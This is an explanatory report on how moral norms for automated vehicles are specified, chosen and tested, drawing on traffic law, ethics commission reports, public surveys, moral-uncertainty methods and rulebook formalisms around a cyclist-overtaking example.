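# Encoding Moral Norms in Learning Autonomous Vehicles: Specification, Testing and Updating

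## How vehicles learn to drive and where moral norms enter

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Engineers produce much of these vehicles' behaviour through machine learning, training neural networks on recorded driving instead of coding every manoeuvre. A norm here is any standard of how one ought to drive, whether it comes from law, custom or morality. Encoding moral norms in the vehicles means deciding how they ought to treat the people around them, expressing that decision in a form a machine can apply, and checking that the driving still matches it after each software update.

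The subject belongs partly to vehicle safety engineering and partly to machine ethics, which *Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues) describes as the study of how to give autonomous systems ethical values. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) doubts that the trolley problem, in which a vehicle must choose whom to kill, is the most important problem to solve, though popular writing has dwelt on it. Everyday traffic supports that doubt, because smaller questions come up on every trip, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, when to yield and who carries the risk of an overtake.

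### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks where the vehicle can drive. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug or replace one module without touching the rest. The design also makes it easier to write norms as explicit rules. A rule about cyclists, for example, needs an object labelled "cyclist" and the distance to it, and the chain produces both.

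The weak points of a modular driving system are the interfaces between its modules. Engineers may tune a perception module to a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. The planner also receives a simplified scene that has lost information the sensors captured. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents end-to-end training as the response to this problem. The developer trains the whole system, from sensor input to driving output, to improve the final driving, so correcting errors in the plan also corrects how the network represents the scene. The part that maps a situation to a manoeuvre is called the driving policy.

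Guan and colleagues call a driving system "end-to-end" when its parts are trained together for the driving goal. Some early systems used a single opaque network to go straight from camera image to steering angle. Most current ones keep some internal structure, and Guan and colleagues list object queries, occupancy maps and safety filters among the parts that remain.

With version 12 of its driving software, Tesla moved its city driving to a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024). Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, from a 2023 recall, gives an idea of what such code looked like. It describes new logic for yellow lights, which weighed the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and clear the junction, and the distance the car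 would cover before the light turned red. Someone who thought that trade-off too bold could find the code for it and change it, whereas a trained network has no single line that contains the trade-off.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also trains its components jointly, but has them output explicit objects and road elements alongside the network's internal codes, partly so that separate software can check a proposed trajectory. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo warned that its competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. That warning deserves some skepticism because Waymo is describing its rivals. Still, a norm about cyclists is far easier to check in a system that represents cyclists in a form engineers can read.

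### Learning between releases

Nearly all "learning from road experience" happens at the company, not in the car as it drives. The fleet records its trips, and the company retrains the network on its own computers, then sends every vehicle the same new version of the driving software, called a release.

The simplest form of training is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce what a driver did in each recorded situation. Its known flaw is drift. A small error puts the vehicle in a position that good drivers seldom get into, and because the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, the next error is larger. Developers therefore add practice in simulation. Waymo describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy learns by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards or penalties for what it does in a simulator. The outer loop starts with logs of the fleet's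 driving on the road, in which a second model, the Critic, flags poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and deploys it only once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

Retraining can also undo good driving behaviour that a system has already learned. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two research planners on seven groups of logged scenarios, one group at a time, and then had them drive in simulation. Before the updates, one planner passed 48 of 56 test scenarios. After one common method of updating, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed only two that it had previously failed. Mixing stored examples from earlier groups into the later training reduced the 28 failures to one. Across the 24 main runs, no method measurably improved on the planner already in service. The test panel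 was small and the stream of updates artificial, so these results are weak evidence about any company's fleet. But they show that good behaviour in one release does not guarantee good behaviour in the next, which matters as much for moral norms as for driving skills.

Some makers have begun to let individual cars behave differently. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance product, so a human must watch the road at all times, but its training resembles that of driverless systems. Version 15, which reached early users in November 2026, draws on an owner's parking history when it picks a space. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that it can also slow for speed cameras, and that if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera, the car stores that preference. Elon Musk has promised that cars will gradually remember what each owner does and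 adapt to it. As of July 2026, Tesla had not disclosed whether this learning would take place in the car or in the cloud (赵, 2026, *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了*). A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, interprets the plan as a thin layer of preferences on top of one shared model that can already drive.

If that interpretation is right, this is only a small departure from central retraining so far. It still matters because, as the speed camera example shows, one owner's habit can now weaken the car's response to a legal limit at one spot without an engineer reviewing the change.

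A car that rewrote its own driving policy would be much harder to approve. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on the approval of automated driving systems in June 2026. Meeting notes on the site describe drafts that relied less on pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. All three require a known software version. The evidence in a safety case describes the software that the maker tested, but a car that had since changed itself would be running different software. Monitoring pools reports from many identical vehicles, and no other vehicle would be identical to a self-modified car. Nobody would have checked the modified car for the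 kind of loss that Li and colleagues measured, either.

Regulators may well make central updates easier. A Dutch paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes to govern AI through the maker's own processes, including change control, so that each model update doesn't need re-approval. But change control requires someone to review each change, and learning inside the car leaves no point for that review. A limited set of stored preferences is easier to allow, because the maker can test the most extreme settings in advance and forbid anything beyond them.

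### Law, custom and morality on the road

Driving norms have different sources. A legal rule, such as the ban on crossing a solid centre line, binds because an authority enacted it. A road custom, such as keeping pace with traffic that runs a little over the limit, binds because other drivers expect it. A moral norm concerns what people owe one another regardless of law or custom. For example, a driver should not endanger a cyclist to save a few seconds.

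Often all three agree. When they conflict, a system that learned from recordings of human driving tends to follow custom, because the recordings show how people customarily drive. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission seeking European approval for FSD (Supervised), asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. As evidence, Tesla offers 708 European samples in which the system was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. This is decent evidence that the system follows custom, but more samples would not show whether custom should prevail over the posted limit.

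The running example involves all three kinds of norm. An automated car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road. The centre line is solid, and another car is approaching in the distance. The automated car can wait behind the cyclist, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room.

Suppose the cyclist rides at 15 km/h, the automated car passes at a steady 40 km/h, and the oncoming car travels at 50 km/h. To get from 10 metres behind the cyclist to 10 metres ahead, the automated car must gain about 25 metres, including its own length, which takes 3.6 seconds. In that time it covers 40 metres and the oncoming car covers 50, so the pass uses up 90 metres of road. If the oncoming car starts 200 metres away, 110 metres remain at the end, or more than four seconds before the two would meet. If it starts 100 metres away, the margin is 0.4 seconds. Crossing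 the line breaks the same law in both cases, but it puts people in serious danger only in the second. Following the cyclist for half a kilometre instead would add about 75 seconds to the trip, and drivers stuck behind may lose patience and try to overtake both the car and the cyclist.

A norm conflict is a situation in which no available action satisfies every norm that applies. Whether this scene is one depends on how someone classifies delay. If "do not hold up traffic needlessly" counts as a norm and the wait counts as needless, every option violates a norm. If delay is only an inconvenience, waiting satisfies every norm and there is no conflict. Charisi and colleagues similarly define a dilemma as a choice between options that each violate a considered judgment, meaning a common-sense agreement about what is right in a particular case. A machine has no such judgments until someone supplies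 them, and a developer can decide without noticing whether a 75-second delay violates a norm.

Many apparent conflicts disappear when a norm includes its exceptions. A defeasible norm applies by default, except in recognised cases. If a traffic code lets drivers cross a solid line to get round an obstruction, the ban on crossing is defeasible, and the question becomes whether a moving cyclist is an obstruction. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that early work on encoding traffic law already treated legal duties this way, as obligations that stand but that a driver may sometimes breach with justification.

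### Written, learned and hybrid norms

Machine ethics offers three approaches to giving a machine such norms: written rules, learned norms, and hybrids of the two. Most writers call the first two "top-down" and "bottom-up", but Winfield and colleagues reverse those labels, so the plainer names are safer.

With written rules, people state the norms and the software checks possible actions against them. Charisi and colleagues describe one such design, in which an agent holds a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components mark which principles each possible action would breach, and the agent takes the action with the least serious breach. A rulebook, which is a set of driving rules with a priority order, applies the same idea to trajectories. Fisher, List and colleagues write in *Engineering Moral Machines* that the main advantage of this approach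 is that engineers can in principle prove that the reasoning works as intended. However, moral rules are vague, depend on context and conflict with one another, and nobody has fully formalized common-sense morality. For example, engineers must turn "leave enough room" into a number before software can check it, and any single number will be wrong on some roads.

Developers can train a system on examples labelled with the right moral verdicts, without first having a finished moral theory. In one early system, which Charisi and colleagues also describe, each example contained two actions, one more ethical than the other, with whole-number scores for features such as harm and benefit. The software worked out a general preference rule from these pairs. Tesla tells regulators that safe distances and respect for traffic rules emerge from imitating good human drivers, and that the result is "incompatible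 with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Fisher and colleagues warn that learning is slow and error-prone, that people disagree about the right verdicts, and that the finished system may be unable to explain its choices. They also advise that training should ideally take place before deployment, with some test of the resulting moral behaviour.

A hybrid may start from written rules and adjust them through experience, or it may run a learned component and a written one side by side. In their report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher and colleagues found the advantages of a hybrid unclear. Waymo's vehicles now use one that combines a learned driver with a separate check on its output, which the company adopted for reasons of safety rather than moral theory. Deployment is ahead of research here. Winfield and colleagues counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots,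 all in laboratories and none of them a road vehicle.

Whichever approach a developer takes, a norm can enter the system in three places. One is the specification, the written statement of acceptable driving that developers design and test against. Manas and colleagues show how such rules can be built directly into planners that search for the best trajectory. A minimum following distance becomes an inequality that every trajectory must satisfy, while a rule that allows exceptions becomes a penalty that the planner weighs against its other objectives. In a learned driver, a written rule has no effect until someone uses it in training or checks the driving against it.

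Norms also enter through training, when developers choose which recordings the policy imitates and set the rewards and penalties in simulation. If most recorded drivers squeeze past cyclists, the policy will learn to do the same unless the developer removes those clips or penalises the behaviour. Changes to training can be hard to see from outside. Tesla's notes for a June 2026 release, in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgrade to reinforcement learning and, separately, the mitigation of "minor tailgating behaviors". Following distance is a norm about other people's safety, and Tesla revised it without stating a distance in the notes.

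The last place is the runtime guard, a separate component that checks the driving policy's proposed action against norms and blocks or replaces it.

Encoding one norm but not a related one can be worse than encoding neither. Suppose a developer forbids the car to cross a solid line, because the law is clear and the line is easy to detect, but leaves clearance to whatever the network learned from human drivers. The car can then either wait behind the cyclist or pass close, which is quicker and breaks no explicit rule.

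## Choosing the norms from law, ethics commissions and public opinion

A developer deciding how a car should treat a cyclist can look to the law, the reports of ethics commissions, surveys of the public and moral philosophy. These sources have different kinds of authority. A legislature can bind everyone on the road, including those who disagree, because voters can replace it and courts enforce its laws. But legislatures wrote most traffic rules for human drivers and left much to the drivers' judgment. An ethics commission gives reasons for its rules and can address questions the law does not yet cover, though nobody has to obey it. Surveys show what people would accept, which may differ from what is right. Moral philosophers offer the most detailed arguments of the four sources, but they also disagree the most.

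The developer's own opinion has the weakest claim to set the norms. A passenger who dislikes how one company's cars drive can choose another company, but a cyclist who shares the road with those cars never agreed to how they drive.

### The German and EU ethics reports

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). A former constitutional judge chaired its 14 members, who included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of its 20 rules deal with unavoidable harm. Rule 7 requires the car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. Under Rule 8, a real dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation to standardise in advance. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender,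 or physical or mental constitution. The commission wanted developers to prevent dilemmas through defensive driving and limits on where the vehicles operate.

The members knew that Rule 7 could have harmful consequences. A car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian may cause an oil spill, and damage to some property could cut off a city's electricity. They kept the rule because it offered the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases and engineers could implement it, whereas software that could predict such consequences did not yet exist.

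The commission was less settled on whether the number of people harmed should matter. It held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, and cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court rejected a law that allowed the military to shoot down hijacked airliners. But it also accepted, in Rule 9, that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The argument rests on an analogy with vaccination. Nobody knows before a trip who the victims will be, so programming that lowers the risk equally for everyone is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms.

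That condition is hard to meet. A policy that cuts every road user's yearly chance of death from 4 to 3 in 100,000 passes, but one that cuts it to 2 for car occupants and leaves it at 4 for pedestrians fails, even if it saves more lives in total. The members also could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group that advised the European Commission, made 20 recommendations and treated dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. The reason was partly practical, because a car cannot reliably predict what each manoeuvre would cause, and it is hard to pinpoint when routine balancing of risks becomes a dilemma. The group considers the car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car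 followed the group's principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. A developer therefore has to justify the car's approach speed and clearance, but does not need to write a separate rule for crashes.

The EU group's principles for ordinary driving are more demanding than the German ones. No category of road user may face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving, and this applies to each new model or update, so a good fleet average is not enough. Benefits such as less congestion cannot compensate for more physical harm. This is the group's nearest equivalent to putting life before property. The group also suggests that cars could correct existing inequalities. If cyclists die disproportionately often for the time they spend on the road, a car may give them extra space even if this disadvantages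 less vulnerable users, provided the total harm to those users does not rise.

The two reports' norms on age are compatible. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by age, but only in unavoidable accidents. Bonnefon and colleagues would let a car slow down and leave more room for young children, because children move less predictably. Taken together, the norms let a car use age to predict how someone will move, but not to rank whose life matters more. Engineers can separate these uses in written rules. In a learned driving policy, the same internal signal for "child" may influence both, so a developer who adopts both norms also needs evidence that the car's extra care around children has not become a preference about whom to hit in an unavoidable accident.

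### What the law already decides

In 2021 the German parliament added rules for driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, a law that dates from 1909. Section 1e(2) of the current edition, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), requires an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legally protected interests when harm to one or another is unavoidable, with the protection of human life as the highest priority;
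- applies no further weighting by personal characteristics when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

These clauses are unchanged from the original bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). In its explanatory memorandum, the government wrote that it was following the ethics commission and that any such rule must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. It chose a general rule because a list of specific dilemmas would always have gaps.

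Section 1e(2) is narrower than the commission's rules. It omits the ban on offsetting victims and the rule that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A developer who programmed a car to minimise the number of deaths would not obviously breach Section 1e(2), though the constitution might still prohibit this.

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex) repeat the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. They also fill one of the gaps by forbidding the system to put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left both clauses unchanged. It mainly prepares the way for unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated parking, while other uses remain limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

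For everyday driving, the German provisions on breaking traffic rules matter more than those on dilemmas. If a driverless car could continue only by violating traffic law, it must put itself in a minimal-risk state, stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve it. The German government gives the example of a stationary obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round the obstacle one by one. The government expected that early driverless cars might need a person to approve that manoeuvre.

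The cyclist is a different case because the car can legally continue at 15 km/h and does not need to ask. Germany's road traffic regulations also require at least 2 metres of clearance when a car overtakes a cyclist outside built-up areas. A car 1.9 metres wide would therefore need 3.9 metres beside the cyclist, more than the full width of a typical 3.5-metre lane. Because crossing the line is also illegal, the car has to wait behind the cyclist.

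In Britain, by contrast, Rule 129 of the Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, if the road is clear. The cyclist at 15 km/h falls just within this exception. But the rule doesn't specify how far away an oncoming car must be for the road to count as clear, nor does Britain's general standard of a careful and competent driver, so somebody still has to choose that distance.

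### What the public prefers

The largest survey of moral opinion about automated cars is the Moral Machine, an online game that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each player saw 13 scenarios in which a car with failed brakes had to stay on course or swerve, and each choice killed different characters. The game varied, largely at random, the characters' number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival.

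"The Moral Machine Experiment" collected about 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also tended to spare people of higher status and people who were crossing legally.

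Countries fell into three broad clusters. A Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe. Players in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan, had a weaker preference for the young. Those in a Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries, favoured humans over pets less strongly and women over men more strongly. A maker that followed these results country by country would have to protect older pedestrians more in some countries than in others.

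Players agreed with the German Rule 7 that people come before animals, but their preference for sparing the young directly conflicts with Rule 9. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the experiment's designers, later chaired the EU group, which did not recommend following that preference either.

Two years before the Moral Machine results, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported a conflict within people's own preferences. In one of its six online surveys, which had 1,928 US participants in total, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants liked the idea of other people buying such cars, but preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves and their families. The median stated likelihood of buying a car was 21 on a 100-point scale if the government required it to minimise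 deaths, compared with 59 if it was unregulated.

The paper warns that such regulation could lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. The answers concern imaginary purchases, so they are weak evidence of what buyers would do. Many people now ride in driverless taxis, and a rider is less likely to compare crash policies than someone choosing a family car. Still, the finding is a good reason to settle the question by law. A maker that adopted impartial norms on its own might lose customers to a rival, whereas the EU clause on people outside the vehicle applies to every maker seeking approval under those rules.

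### Whether preferences settle what is right

Critics of the Moral Machine object that a count of preferences cannot show how a car ought to behave. If most players would save an executive before a homeless person, that shows their attitudes to homeless people, which may be prejudiced. Respondents to the 2016 surveys also gave one answer as citizens and another as buyers. Somebody must decide which answer counts, and using another survey to decide would raise the same problem.

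The Moral Machine's format also shaped the answers, because players had to choose which group to sacrifice and had no option to treat both alike. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added that option and found that most people chose it for features such as age, sex and status. This weakens the claim that the public wants cars to favour the young. The Moral Machine's sample was also self-selected and included many young, educated men.

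Researchers who collect such data do not generally claim that the majority is right. Awad and his co-authors argued in 2018 that policymakers need to know where the public will resist a rule, even if there are good reasons to adopt it. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy* (2020), by Awad, Anderson, Anderson and Liao, proposes that researchers write short cases in which accepted values conflict, ask the public what should happen, and use machine learning to extract principles that summarise the answers. These principles are compact enough for people to read and criticise.

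In the cyclist example, the cases could vary the clearance, the delay and the distance to the oncoming car. The extracted principle might allow crossing the line when the delay exceeds 30 seconds and the oncoming car is at least 200 metres away. An ethics panel could then reject the principle if following it put the cyclist at more risk than waiting would.

This answers only part of the objection. Ethical principles now limit what the public can choose, so a survey that never mentions social status cannot produce a rule about it. But whoever selects the values and writes the cases has much of the power over the result, and must justify those choices on grounds other than the survey. The approach works best when the public is choosing among several morally acceptable answers.

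### Weighing rival moral theories

Philosophers have proposed a way to act when nobody knows which moral theory is correct. Bhargava and Kim (2017) applied it to cars in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty*. The decision-maker assigns each theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is true, and each theory scores the available actions. An action's expected moral value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory:

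expected value of an action = Σ (credence in theory × theory's score for the action)

In the example of the cyclist on a British road, the oncoming car is 200 metres away. A welfare theory, with credence 0.6, is based on the total delay and risk to everyone. Under a duty theory, with credence 0.4, it is objectionable to impose avoidable risk on others for one's own convenience. The scores below are invented.

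| Action | Welfare theory (0.6) | Duty theory (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Cross the line and leave room | 9 | 5 | 7.4 |

Crossing scores higher, but the calculation assumes that a point on one theory's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's, and neither theory provides a way to convert between them. If the duty theory's scores were twice as large, waiting would get 10.4 and crossing 9.4, so the car should wait. Any multiplier above 1.5 reverses the answer. The duty theory ranks the actions the same way whichever multiplier is used, so it gives the developer no basis for choosing one.

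MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) avoids the comparison by treating theories as voters that only rank the actions. Under each theory, an action earns one point per alternative it beats, multiplied by the credence in that theory. Crossing then gets 1.6 points in total, waiting 1.4 and squeezing past none.

Rankings also have a defect, because adding an option that neither theory ranks first can change the winner. This happens if the car has a fourth option, pulling over until the cyclist is out of sight, which the welfare theory ranks last and the duty theory ranks just behind waiting. Waiting then gets 2.4 points and crossing 2.2, so waiting becomes the winner. This is a serious problem for a planner that may compare hundreds of candidate trajectories.

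These methods are therefore poorly suited to running inside the car. They are more useful during design, for checking how much a decision depends on disputed assumptions. Squeezing past ranks last under both theories, so it loses regardless of how much credence each theory receives or what scale is used. The choice between waiting and crossing depends on numbers that no one can defend precisely, so the developer should treat it as a policy decision that needs outside approval.

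### Assigning and recording the decision

A workable procedure starts with the law and uses the other sources only for what the law leaves open.

| Kind of norm | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal duty or permission | The legislature | Two metres of clearance for a cyclist on a German country road |
| Basic protection of persons | The legislature or, where it has not acted, an ethics commission; no popular vote can override it | No ranking of victims by age |
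| Number missing from a legal standard | The developer proposes it from safety evidence; an independent body approves it | How far away an oncoming car must be before the road counts as clear |
| Sharing of risk between groups | The regulator, after consulting the groups affected | More space for cyclists, less for oncoming cars |
| Courtesy and convenience | The public, through surveys of people inside and outside the cars | How long to hold up a queue before pulling over |

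The order matters because an item that looks like courtesy can turn out to involve risk. Holding up a queue is only an inconvenience until drivers behind start to overtake dangerously, and then the regulator should have a say. Bonnefon and colleagues apply a similar test to traffic rules, which a vehicle may break for safety but not for comfort or efficiency.

Each decision also needs a written record that someone outside the company can check. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving asked for programming guidance to be public, as transparent as possible and subject to review by a qualified independent body. For the British cyclist, an entry could contain the following:

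- **Norm:** Cross the line to pass a cyclist at 16 km/h or less only if at least four seconds will remain before the car would meet oncoming traffic. Otherwise wait.
- **Authority:** Rule 129 for the permission to cross. The four seconds are the developer's proposal, with the name of the reviewer who approved them.
- **Alternatives rejected:** Never crossing, and a two-second margin, with the reasons against each.
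- **Disagreement:** Which reviewers or groups of road users objected, and whether a different moral theory would change the result.
- **Scope and review:** The countries and software releases to which the norm applies, and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a change in the law or a near miss.

The developer should also log each use of the exception. The EU approval rules on EUR-Lex require a vehicle's recorder to keep the start of an intentional lane crossing only if an event such as emergency braking or a collision follows within 30 seconds. A car that meets only this minimum could repeatedly cross solid lines without incident and keep no record of the crossings.

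## Writing norms as ranked rules

Before software can apply a rule written in English, such as "cross the line only if four seconds will remain", engineers have to choose quantities the car can measure, combine them into a logical formula, and define a score for how badly a trajectory breaks the formula. They also have to rank the rules, because on some roads the car cannot follow all of them.

### From a sentence to a formula

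The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* advises British drivers, in Rule 163, to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and more at higher speeds. A formula for the 1.5 metres needs three measurable terms:

- *speed*, the car's own speed;
- *gap*, the sideways distance from the car's mirror to the nearest part of the cyclist or the bicycle;
- *alongside*, which is true from 5 metres before the car reaches the cyclist until 5 metres after it has passed.

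The Highway Code contains none of these definitions, and each one affects how the car drives. If "alongside" meant only while the two vehicles overlap, the car could obey the rule and still cut in just ahead of the other vehicle's front wheel. If the car measured the gap from its doors instead of its mirror, every pass would be closer than the logged distance.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens, turns these terms into a rule:

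always (alongside and speed ≤ 48 km/h → gap ≥ 1.5 m)

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must also be true". The formula doesn't cover faster passes, because "more space" doesn't specify how much. The developer has to choose an amount, for example an extra 10 centimetres for every 5 km/h.

Rule 163 also tells drivers to wait behind the cyclist if they cannot leave that much room. This rule can be written with the operator "until", so that the car stays behind until there is room and the road is clear. In its standard form, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. A checker using this form would report a violation if a car followed a cyclist to the end of the road without getting a chance to pass. Logicians also have a weaker "until" that drops this requirement, but an engineer has to know to choose it.

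Researchers have translated a fair amount of traffic law this way. According to Manas and colleagues, Esterle and colleagues formalised German highway rules on safe distance and overtaking, and Maierhofer and colleagues encoded right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. Rizaldi and colleagues also verified their safe-distance rule with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Most projects cover only part of a traffic code because encoding a whole one takes a lot of work.

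A formula that is only true or false gives poor guidance when the car cannot satisfy it. If every available pass is closer than 1.5 metres, the formula is equally false for a pass at 1.4 metres and one at 0.3 metres. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, gives the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the rule. Here the margin is the smallest gap during the pass minus 1.5 metres, and a negative margin becomes a violation score.

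In the running example, the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, mirrors included. Suppose the cyclist's right elbow is 0.8 metres from the kerb. If the car passes with its right side touching the centre line, the gap is 3.5 − 1.9 − 0.8 = 0.8 metres. That is 0.7 metres short of the full 1.5 metres, so the violation score is 0.7 metres. If the car leaves the full 1.5 metres, it extends 0.7 metres over the line. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, suggest scoring lane keeping by the greatest distance the car intrudes into the next lane. Once the car is touching the line, any extra clearance for the cyclist increases the lane-keeping violation by the same amount.

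The developer must also decide how to combine scores over time and over people, which determines whether many small impositions can outweigh one serious danger. Suppose the rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance, and the car could pass either one cyclist at 0.8 metres or a group of ten at 1.4 metres each. Adding up the shortfalls gives 0.7 metres for the single cyclist and 1.0 for the group, so passing the single cyclist scores better. Taking the largest shortfall gives 0.7 for the single cyclist and 0.1 for the group, so passing the group scores better. Xiao and colleagues allow either method.

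### Words that someone has to define

Drivers interpret much of a highway code's wording as they drive. For example, the exception for slow cyclists in Rule 129 of the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* applies only "if necessary, provided the road is clear". The law behind the rule, *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016), says "safe" where the Highway Code uses "clear".

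| Wording | Where it occurs | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" | The legal exceptions to the solid line | Whose safety counts, and how large a margin is enough |
| "necessary" | The same exceptions, and Rule 129 | Necessary for what purpose |
| "clear" | Rule 129 | How far ahead, and whether road that the car cannot see counts |
| "more space" | Rule 163 | How much more at each speed |
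| "long queue" | Rule 169, on holding up traffic | How many vehicles, and for how long |

The regulations permit crossing if it is safe and necessary "in order to pass a pedal cycle", which supports reading "necessary" to mean that the car has to cross in order to pass. A stricter reading, in which passing itself must be necessary, would cancel the exception for cyclists, since a car can always stay behind a bicycle. In a 3.5-metre lane, the car has to cross to pass. In a 4.2-metre lane, it could leave this cyclist 1.5 metres and stay on its own side, so the exception would not apply.

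"Clear" should mean no oncoming car within 190 metres, because the pass uses up 90 metres and a four-second margin at the two cars' combined speed of 25 metres per second adds another 100. The rule should require the car to confirm that the road is empty over that distance. Requiring only "no detected car within 190 metres" would be dangerous, because the detector also reports nothing when a bend or the brow of a hill blocks its view. The rule also needs an assumed speed for a car that has not yet come into view. If that speed is 60 mph, the limit for ordinary two-way roads, the required distance rises to about 290 metres.

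### Rulebooks

Once each rule can score outcomes, the developer can rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car. The rules don't forbid any outcome outright, because sometimes all of them are bad and the car must still do something.

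A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a pre-order, which here is the relation "ranks no higher than". In a pre-order, every rule ranks no higher than itself, and if A ranks no higher than B and B ranks no higher than C, then A ranks no higher than C. Two rules can share a rank or have no ranking between them.

Ranking the rules also ranks the outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. When the rules are ranked in a single line from top to bottom, this works like alphabetical order. Outcomes are compared on the top rule first, and on each lower rule only if they tie on every rule above it.

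Here are the scores for the cyclist scene, with the oncoming car 200 metres away and the delay measured over half a kilometre.

| Option | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 75 s |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line and leave room | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks highest, and all three options score zero on it. Suppose clearance and the solid line both rank above delay but are not ranked against each other. Waiting then beats squeezing past on clearance and beats crossing on the solid line. The rulebook does not rank squeezing past against crossing, but this does not affect the choice because waiting beats both.

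The problem with ranking the rules is that no amount of delay can outweigh crossing the line by 0.7 metres, so the car follows the cyclist for as long as the solid line lasts, even if that takes more than ten minutes. In a weighted sum of costs, enough delay would eventually outweigh the crossing.

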